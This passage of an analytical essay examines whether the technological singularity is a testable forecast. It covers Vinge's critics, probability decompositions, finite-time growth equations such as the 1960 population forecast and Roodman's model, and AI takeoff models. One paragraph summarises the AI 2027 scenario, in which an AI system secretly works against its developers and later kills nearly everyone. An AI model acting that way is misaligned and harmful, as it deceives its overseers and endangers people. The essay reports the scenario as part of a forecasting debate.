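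Vinge also went beyond listing possibilities. He believed that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. In his bad case, two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence wins for good, spy on each other with better and better technology until they take enormous risks in the final hours. He wrote that this might be a real extinction event. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought people were free to choose better or worse initial conditions, though they might not know the right nudge. These views fit his milder claim that progress will become harder to understand, but they contradict his stronger claim if he meant "unknowable" literally. He resolved the contradiction by weakening the stronger claim.

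### Claims that nobody could test

Tim Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, calls the singularity marketing rather than science. He complains that people have redefined the term so often that it is hard to criticize. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, he adds that people who use the term can't decide whether they mean an event horizon, which nobody can see past, or a singularity, where a theory breaks down. In a black hole these are different places. Much of this is about vocabulary, though. Tyler finds the idea of an intelligence explosion reasonable and would like people to go back to calling it that, as Good did.

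The computer scientist Nick Szabo has called the singularity an incoherent and basically religious idea. If it means a point past which we cannot predict, he argued, then the stock market is a constant singularity, and so is most of the weather. When a reader replied that we at least have a general idea of what the world will be like, Szabo pointed to past upheavals that hardly anyone saw coming, such as mass literacy and the sexual revolution. Another reader objected that we do have useful models of share prices and the weather. Share prices, for instance, have tended to rise over long periods, and investors know roughly how much they fluctuate. Vinge's singularity, by contrast, would leave us unable to predict even whether there will be any humans. It also differs from Szabo's past upheavals, because people in 1950 did not know that their expectations about family life would soon prove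 wrong, whereas Vinge claimed to know roughly when ours would, and why.

Eden (2016) notes in *The Singularity Controversy* that many critics consider the singularity a religious idea. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues, for example, described belief in it as fideism, meaning that believers hold it on faith, without adequate argument or evidence. Such a belief can still turn out to be true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a similar objection to what he calls arguments from magic. If a future technology is so far beyond ours that nobody can state its limits, its defenders can answer any claim that it couldn't do something by saying that it won't have that limit.

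Eden's view is milder. He denies scientific status only to what he calls "pulp" singularities, such as the robot uprising in *The Terminator*, and he complains that critics attack film plots instead of the careful writers who reject such plots. He finds three features in all the careful accounts: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Researchers can look for ways to measure the first two. But he explains discontinuity by comparing it to an event horizon, beyond which we cannot understand or foresee events. This comparison reintroduces the part of the idea that is hardest to test.

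The best reply is that a claim about where a model fails can be tested. Vinge told the symposium that he had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. Engineers routinely make claims like this. A steel spring, for example, stretches in proportion to its load, up to a limit. If an engineer says that the formula fails above 50 newtons, anyone can check by hanging weights on the spring.

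Tyler objects that if your model breaks, you have a problem with your model and not an event in the future. The fault does lie in the model, but a formula can fail at a particular point because something in the world changes there. Steel loaded past its elastic limit, for example, stays deformed after the load is removed.

To make the same kind of claim about the singularity, a person has to name the model, the threshold and the size of error that counts as failure. Suppose someone's model is that world output grows by less than 7% a year, as it has for decades. They could claim that this model will fail within ten years of the first AI system that does all the work of a research laboratory more cheaply than people can. If such a system arrives and growth stays at 3% for the next ten years, the claim is false.

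Vinge never made his claim that precise, but he did list signs to watch for. In 1993 he expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment finally became real. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, radical ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers.

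His most interesting sign concerned software. He imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why it was obvious all along that no singularity would happen. The essayist might cite a rule that Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that rule, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to the maximum. Vinge admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software, but he thought engineers' methods would show the direction. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on designing deterministic programs, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable, biological methods. In the second case, he thought that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms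 that suit animals.

This sign has arguably appeared, since engineers train today's leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. But like the rest of Vinge's list, it concerns the years before the singularity. The signs help an observer judge whether superhuman machines are coming, but not whether prediction will fail once they arrive.

In an open discussion of the singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge ranked his scenarios. He thought a very fast takeoff most likely. The second most likely was that no singularity would happen, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson gave up, replying, "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped to examine a definite concept, but concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. As Hanson saw it, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and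 how fast, but did not treat them as part of the concept and would not defend them. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right, but wrote in a message quoted by Hanson (1998) that nobody could debate Vinge's statements until someone turned them into a specific model with "challengeable assumptions".

### Uncertainty as part of a forecast

People who doubt that the singularity is a scientific idea sometimes write as if an uncertain forecast were no forecast at all. That standard is too strict, because stating uncertainty accurately is part of forecasting well. Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to do this for Vinge's idea some years after the symposium. He divided it into three events:

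- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Each event requires the one before, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen asked what range a reasonable person could defend for each of the three probabilities, given how poorly anyone understood brains and intelligence. He allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for the first two and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one chance in 500, and multiplying the highest gives about 73%. With narrower ranges for moderate people, he arrived at roughly 1% to 50%.

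Even a range that wide is more than an admission of ignorance, because it excludes both certainty and flat dismissal. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million has to say which step is so unlikely, and why. One of Nielsen's readers noticed a weakness in the method. Suppose we insert another step between B and C, such as the machines taking any interest in the physical world, and again allow 0.2 to 0.9 for each of the two steps that replace the last one. The lowest answer drops from one in 500 to one in 2,500, though nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen correctly replied that the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one, so a consistent person's answer stays the same. But someone who gives every step a cautious-looking range will get a result that depends partly on how many steps they divided the story into.

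Even so, Nielsen's estimate is more informative than the statement that nobody can tell what will happen, which doesn't give a probability for anything. If the statement means that all outcomes are equally likely, the probabilities depend on how we list the outcomes. With two outcomes, human survival and extinction, survival gets 50%. If we split survival into rich and poor versions, it gets 67%. A forecast can also be accurate about uncertainty without being informative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning will be accurate in the long run but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster would still do better than a rival who promised sunshine every day. Similarly, Vinge's horizon is a useful warning to anyone who extends today's trends far past the arrival of superhuman minds as if the trends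 would continue unchanged.

### Whose horizon it is

How far ahead anyone can see depends partly on the forecaster. In 1998, Alexander Chislenko told the symposium that he preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implied an observer and a position that nobody ever reaches. He thought most people had already passed their own singularity, since they had no useful model of how modern civilisation was changing. Damien Sullivan suspected that the singularity was largely a matter of perspective, because progress bewilders someone who imagines standing still as it passes, while the people at the front move with it and revise their ideas as they go. Hanson saw no sharp horizon and wrote that our vision of the future simply fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

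Tyler argues that the horizon recedes as we approach it, so it can't correspond to any particular future event. He also argues that there is more than one horizon. Small uncertainties grow in every chaotic process, but at very different rates, so some things become unpredictable within seconds, while others stay predictable for billions of years. For example, we can predict where Jupiter will be in a thousand years, but not whether it will rain on a given day next month. Tyler believes that better data, models and computers are extending our horizon faster than the world's growing complexity shortens it. This is plausible in some fields, but he offers no measurement, and faster research could reduce how many years ahead we can predict even while knowledge grows.

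In a discussion beneath his 2008 post *Better word than "singularity"*, the entrepreneur Brad Templeton answered the claim that the horizon always recedes. A reader had suggested that the singularity must already exist, since there is already a point we can't see past. Templeton replied that much about the future is uncertain, but that he meant a world we could not understand even if someone explained it fully. He wrote that a hunter-gatherer from Java could get an education and function in our society, but a *Homo erectus* could not. He thought humans would be like the *Homo erectus* after the singularity, with a limit to their understanding that no amount of information could overcome.

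If he is right, this horizon would stay fixed for anyone with an unmodified human brain. It limits understanding, but people can often predict what they don't understand. According to Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, insects can too. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but it avoids large animals, and this works as a prediction because some of them would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived around humans using equally crude models. Finney and colleagues discussed how we might likewise draw simple conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

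Vinge himself had begun to doubt that the gap in understanding would be so large. In his reply to Hanson, he considered a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose unconscious parts coordinated vast amounts of information. It would seem to us rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge's instinct still favoured a larger gap, but over five or ten years he had found this alternative increasingly plausible.

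### A gradualist's horizon and a dated scenario

In the best-known recent dispute over an intelligence explosion, the sceptics tend to stress the limits of prediction, while the believers tend to be more confident about the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society profoundly but slowly, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits take time to adapt. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today, but write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They argue that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

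Their horizon follows from the growth of knowledge, as Popper's did, and from the way people use technology, which they consider harder to foresee than the technology itself. It therefore doesn't depend on superhuman minds. They think no one knows what social effects AI will have in three to five years, even if its capabilities stop improving now. Chatbot companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived when they wrote. They also cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he conceded.

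Kokotajlo went on to write *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It came out in April 2025 and tells the story of an intelligence explosion, much of it month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has one that programs better than the best humans. That autumn, its staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less well grounded after 2026, when the effects of AI begin to compound, but it continues the story past that point.

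When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would be pretty much like the world of 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered their opponents' lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the AI 2027 view. They believe human choices can lead to radically different futures, and they would rather prepare society to cope with surprises than predict them.

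Anyone who accuses Vinge of passing off ignorance as insight should put the same questions to Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold up fairly well, because they say plainly where their knowledge ends and, within those limits, make some predictions that experiments can prove wrong. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. But they write that they see no need to envision a more distant world because they reject fast takeoff, which is itself a forecast. Waiting for a clearer view works if change is slow, but if there is even a one in ten chance that it will be fast, that view might come too late.

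AI 2027 has the opposite problem, because a story told in dated steps can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. If a scenario contains twenty important steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all twenty happen is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or a little over 1%. Writing down the steps is still useful because it exposes the scenario's assumptions and lets readers check each month's predictions against events.

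Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will settle much. They think researchers measure even the present so poorly, including how quickly people adopt AI, that we often can't tell who was right. We might not know that someone had built human-level AI even after it happened. This problem affects both the singularity's believers and its critics.

### Where the charge applies

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. This definition doesn't mention prediction. He might be wrong about whether the explosion will happen, but he isn't naming something he doesn't know. The table sorts his claim and others by how the four complaints affect them.

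| Claim | Who has made it | Does the charge of ignorance apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman minds | Vinge, when he wrote "unknowable" | Yes, in all four forms |
| Nobody can say what life will be like, but it will be better | Yudkowsky in 1998 | Yes, because the two halves contradict each other |
| Progress will become qualitatively less understandable | Vinge in 1998 | Partly: it is consistent, but someone has to say how to measure understanding |
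| Humans could not understand the new world even with a full explanation | Templeton | Partly: this horizon would not recede, but the claim is hard to test beforehand and leaves room for prediction |
| A particular model will fail past a particular threshold | Vinge, without naming the model | No, once someone names the model and the threshold |
| Each generation of machines will create a more intelligent one | Good, Chalmers | No |
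| Technology and the economy will change faster and faster | Kurzweil, Clark | No |

A claim about the singularity that does more than name our ignorance can still be false. Tyler doubts that machines will suddenly take off on reaching human-level intelligence, because he thinks there is no such level. People differ widely in ability, their jobs differ even more in the intelligence they require, and machines have been taking over that work a piece at a time. Computers already do much of the work of designing computers, so he expects this feedback loop to strengthen gradually. Chalmers and Tyler disagree about facts, so evidence about the pace of machine progress could show which is closer to the truth.

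## When a growth equation runs to infinity

Some ordinary growth equations reach infinity on a date that anyone can calculate, called a *finite-time singularity*. Unlike Vinge's opaque wall, this date comes from a formula, so people can check the formula against events long before the date arrives. The infinite value is impossible, which leaves the question of what a forecaster can learn from such an equation.

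### Doublings that come faster and faster

Let X be the size of something that grows, such as a population, and let X' be the amount it gains per year. Suppose that

X' = gX^(1+e),

where g is a positive constant and e measures how strongly size affects the speed of growth. (Here e is an ordinary variable, not the number 2.718.) Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^e.

If e = 0, the growth rate is always g, and the solution is the exponential X = X0 × exp(gt), where X0 is the starting size. At 7% a year, X doubles about every ten years. After a thousand years it has doubled about a hundred times and is enormous but still finite.

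If e is above 0, the growth rate rises as X rises. This is superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Moving every X to one side and integrating gives

X^(−e) = X0^(−e) − e·g·t.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

T = 1/(e·g·X0^e).

X^(−e) can reach zero only if X becomes infinite, so T is the finite-time singularity. The formula is useless after T; with e = 1, for instance, it gives negative sizes.

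An infinite number of doublings can fit into a finite time because each takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. With e = 1, each takes half as long, so if the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds twenty years, however many doublings we add.

Since g·X0^e is the present growth rate, T = 1/(e × present growth rate). For an economy growing at 3% a year, the equation reaches infinity in 33 years if e = 1, 67 years if e = 0.5, and more than 3,300 years if e = 0.01. Any positive e produces a date, but when e is small, a change too slight to detect in historical data can move the date by thousands of years.

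Growth can also accelerate without reaching infinity. Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of X. The number of digits in X then doubles at regular intervals, but X stays finite. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

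Some economists reject finite-time singularities on principle. Sandberg quotes one group as saying that a plausible theory of knowledge must not give infinite knowledge at any finite future date or zero knowledge at any finite past date. For the equation above, only e = 0 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that nobody has to assume a simple model holds for all time. His objection seems right, because otherwise we would be deciding how knowledge grows before looking at the evidence.

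### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the best-known forecast of this kind in the journal *Science* in November 1960. In most species, they argued, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

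N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, e is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that the authors were partly joking.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

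| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted world population well for over thirty years. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted date. Population and the curve diverged soon afterwards.

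The growth rate fell below the curve's rate roughly twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. According to the economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, which took it below the curve's rate in the 1970s. Tests of this kind of forecast should therefore track the growth rate as well as the total.

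The fit failed because people began having fewer children. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One explanation he discusses is that better technology raised the demand for skills, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that a stable population would need families of just over two children, though they expected this to be extraordinarily hard to achieve.

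A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, instead attributes the problem to the formula's omission of limited resources. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit and gets a curve that fits the population data reasonably well. But the fit doesn't show why growth slows, since the curve would bend in much the same way whether people ran short of food or chose smaller families.

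The first post also reports a reasonable fit with the singularity moved to about 2100 and the exponent changed from 0.99 to 1.17. The 1960 paper gave its date a margin of error of only 5.5 years either way. That margin allowed for scatter in the data but assumed that the equation was right and would stay right. It left out the main risk, that people would change their behaviour.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

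In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the population curve an economic explanation. As Sandberg sets out the model, it has three parts:

1. Output depends on technology, A, and the number of workers, L, as Y = c(AL)^(1−α), where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so doubling the workers less than doubles the output.
2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus lets more people survive.
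3. Technology grows at the rate bL, where b is a constant. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

If output per person is constant, the population must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). With α = 1/3, for example, the population is proportional to A², so it grows twice as fast as technology, at the rate 2bL. Therefore L' = 2bL², which is the equation above with e = 1. Other values of α change the coefficient of L² but not the exponent, so the population still reaches infinity in finite time.

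Kremer tested the model on estimates of human population from a million years ago to 1960. In one regression, he estimated e at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, so the growth rate rose slightly more than in proportion to the population.

The second assumption no longer holds, because richer societies now have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why total output accelerated over the past 10,000 years while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. In Kremer's model, more output leads to more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. More output no longer leads to more people, but the feedback might resume if people could spend output on building machines that produce ideas, which is why the model comes up in arguments about AI.

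### Roodman's random histories

Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. (All his figures are in dollars of 1990.)

He also examined why most economic models don't explode. In Robert Solow's standard model, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that the economy doesn't affect, which keeps growth steady. If people can also invest output in technology and labour, steady growth is almost impossible. Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by an amount equal to current output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and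 doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next two generations it rises to 36 and then to 1,764, with the growth rate increasing each time.

Real history is much less regular, so Roodman added chance. In his equation the growth rate is

sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is gross world product, s and δ are constants, and B plays the part of e. The constant δ allows for depreciation. A shock affects everything that comes later, since a plague that reduces output also slows the growth that would have followed. When he simulated twenty alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, the economy exploded before 3000 BCE in one of them, while in others it still hadn't exploded by 5000 CE.

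Roodman hoped that including randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. But in his preferred fit, the probability that the world economy would never reach infinity, starting from its 2019 level, was about 1 in 10^69. That fit gave a B of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

The date changed only moderately when Roodman varied the data. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BCE gave 2041, or 2060 if he also used annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade. Raising or lowering the ancient figures to allow for their uncertainty gave 2043 and 2050. But all these runs used the same equation, and he notes that his ranges don't account for the possibility that its structure is wrong.

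The equation did less well in a separate test, in which Roodman fitted it only to data up to a given date and compared its predictions with the next observation. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, four observations in a row have been low. If the equation were right, the percentiles should have been spread evenly. Roodman concluded that it cannot fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

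If we leave out the shocks and δ, the formula for T implies that a singularity in 2047 with B = 0.55 requires the world economy to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had actually taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year, and growth since then has averaged roughly 3%. On the same smooth curve, growth should reach 10% a year around 2029 and 30% around 2041. Forecasters can therefore test the equation well before 2047, and so far growth has been slower than it predicts.

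### How good the ancient numbers are

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks the data behind these equations are too poor to support them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the hypothesis that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend does.

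The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. A standard set of estimates, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which looks like clear acceleration. But if 255 million people were alive in the year 1, 50% more than the estimate, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed. An error of this size is quite possible, since Roodman cites a margin of 75% either way for that date.

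The same problem undermines Scott Alexander's claim, in the blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. The economist would have needed measurements of world output that nobody made at the time. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), Ron Nielsen fitted hyperbolic curves to world and regional growth and found no point at which stagnation gave way to takeoff. His conclusion about the early centuries is also only as reliable as the figures he used.

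Christiano accepted that the data from before 1500 are very noisy, but he argued that removing them also removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration. In his view, growth since 1500, where the data are better, fits that pattern well. He thought a rival model with three separate exponential eras needed more adjustable parameters and still fitted the recent centuries badly.

In a reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman said that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, while a singularity requires only that B be greater than 0. He also wanted critics to state how large and how independent the errors around a curve should be, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he conceded that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics might add little to ordinary argument, and he was open to the idea that growth had sped up in episodes.

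In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the broad pattern, since the world economy grows much faster now than in ancient times. The dispute over ancient data weakens any argument that relies on a precise exponent, including any forecast of a precise date.

### What an infinite result tells a forecaster

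A growth equation that runs to infinity can still forecast well for decades. A person who used the 1960 formula to estimate the population of 1990 would have been only about 5% too low. Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually, and another for it to do so "before Christmas". The equation must fail at some point, since no real quantity becomes infinite, and a forecaster might prefer the easiest response, which is to ignore it and assume steady growth.

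The impossible date also sets a deadline. In 1960, anyone could have reasoned that since the population cannot become infinite in 2026, growth must depart from the formula before then. They could also have worked out an earlier deadline, because births alone have rarely raised any country's population by much more than 4% a year, and under the formula the whole world reaches that rate in 2002. The formula therefore had to fail by about 2002, and it did. This reasoning gives the latest date for a change but doesn't show whether the cause will be famine, war or smaller families.

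Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in a 2001 paper that Sandberg quotes, make the stronger claim that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as water changes abruptly when it boils. A forecaster who accepts this should expect a large change, upward or downward, near the date of the singularity. When Roodman added natural resources to one simulation, the economy took off and then collapsed as the resources ran out. Rein Taagepera's 1979 model of population, technology and resources, which Sandberg also describes, never reaches infinity, but it can still shift very quickly from one kind of growth to another.

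This claim, like Vinge's claim that models will fail, can be tested only once someone specifies which quantity will change, by how much and between which dates. The pattern of world population growth did change before 2026, but over decades, which is poor support for the idea of an abrupt transition.

Kendiukhov adopts this reading for AI. His model, in which AI eventually takes over the work of improving AI, gives a date for the singularity. He goes further and writes that the resulting transition would make further forecasts impossible. The mathematics doesn't support that conclusion, because another model might continue to give usable answers after this equation stops giving them at T.

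In physics, an infinity usually means that a theory has been taken beyond the conditions where it works. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. According to the physics of the time, the electrons should have radiated away their energy and crashed into the nucleus in far less than a second. Physicists looked for a better theory instead of taking this as a prediction about atoms, and eventually found quantum mechanics. Hut says physicists see the singularity at the centre of a black hole the same way, as a placeholder for a theory they don't yet have.

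On this view, a forecaster can conclude before the date only that the equation will become inaccurate and that it leaves something out, not that anything dramatic will happen. Atoms don't change when the planetary model breaks down, because it never described them accurately. It is more useful to look for the missing factor. Roodman suggests several, including the time people take to adopt new technology. In his equation, innovations spread instantly. With realistic delays, output could become extremely large but never infinite.

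Hut applies the comparison too broadly, though. His main example of a misleading technological trend is Moore's law, which is exponential and so never reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential trends can end, but a forecaster needs evidence about chips to know when this one will.

If these infinities aren't real, the word "singularity" may be a poor choice. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between the journalist George Dvorsky and the writer Ramez Naam, Naam says the term means dividing by zero, so people should drop it if nothing goes to infinity. Dvorsky, who expects machine superintelligence, answers that nobody claims AI will become infinitely capable, only that it may become very capable quite fast. But he eventually agrees to retire the term because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know".

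### S-curves and their ceilings

The inflexion point that Theodore Modis identifies with the singularity is the middle of an S-curve. The standard version, which Sandberg includes in his review, comes from the logistic equation

X' = r(K − X)X,

where r is a constant and K is a ceiling. While X is far below K, growth looks exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, X is gaining more per year than at any other time, and after that the gains shrink. Korotayev, who fits simple curves to the history of life and civilisation, likewise reads the singularity he calculates as a turning point after which change slows down.

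A forecaster may find it very hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential early on. When a quantity on an S-curve is at 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5% lower than it was at the start, and errors in the data can easily hide that difference. An exponential extrapolation can therefore look excellent until quite late.

Walsh gives a reason to expect ceilings in AI. If each generation of a self-improving system gains only half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. This is the doubling argument in reverse, because infinitely many steps add up to limited progress. But he doesn't show that the gains will shrink by half each time. If they shrank more slowly, the ceiling could be far higher, or there might be none.

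The plain logistic curve also doesn't fit the past acceleration of growth. Its growth rate, r(K − X), falls from the start, while the growth rates of population and output rose over the centuries. An S-curve that fits this history has to combine the feedback of the earlier equations with a ceiling. The simplest version is X' = gX²(1 − X/K), in which the growth rate rises until X reaches half of K and then falls.

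Anyone who uses this curve has to estimate K, the ceiling, which can be as difficult as dating a singularity. World population growth peaked in 1968, when there were about 3.55 billion people. If that was half the ceiling, the ceiling is about 7.1 billion, but the population passed that number in the early 2010s and is still growing.

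## How takeoff models replace the horizon with parameters

Takeoff models represent AI research as a loop in which people and AI systems improve software, and better software can do more research. The modeller sets the strength of each link, and together these strengths determine whether progress accelerates, continues steadily or slows. A curve fitted to world population or output leaves out AI research, so it can't show whether better AI would speed up that research.

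Software here means everything that makes AI better on the same chips, including learning methods, training data and code. If AI systems needed half as much computing power to run, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the computers it already owned. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that modellers concentrate on this loop because an improved system can go to work almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

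### One number that sets the direction

Suppose that AI systems already do all the research on AI and nobody adds any computers. Let R be the total research done so far and S the level of the software. The simplest model has two assumptions:

1. S = R^r. Each time the total research doubles, the software doubles r times. This r is the returns parameter.
2. R grows at a rate proportional to S. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month.

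For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of the software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the research now goes twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but the research is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.3 months and the third 4.8. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into about 55 months, at which point growth reaches infinity. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last, so it lasts 19% longer. At r = 1, the research needed and the speed of research both double each time, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential.

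The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first again takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | About 9,000 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
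| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Good ideas get harder to find in every row, including the last. Progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

A researcher can estimate r from history by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency have grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year. If algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, as one estimate suggests, r is 1. Another estimate listed in the paper covers more of the work that goes into a model and gives a tenfold yearly gain, which would make r about 2.1. Chan and colleagues instead rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research,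 with a lot of uncertainty around each.

### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson built one of the first formal models of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that is ten times as efficient counts the same as ten times as many chips.

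The user of Davidson's takeoff model enters how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all human cognitive work, how quickly spending on chips can grow, and how strongly research improves chips and software. The user also chooses a gap, which is the ratio of that training requirement to the requirement for an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000.

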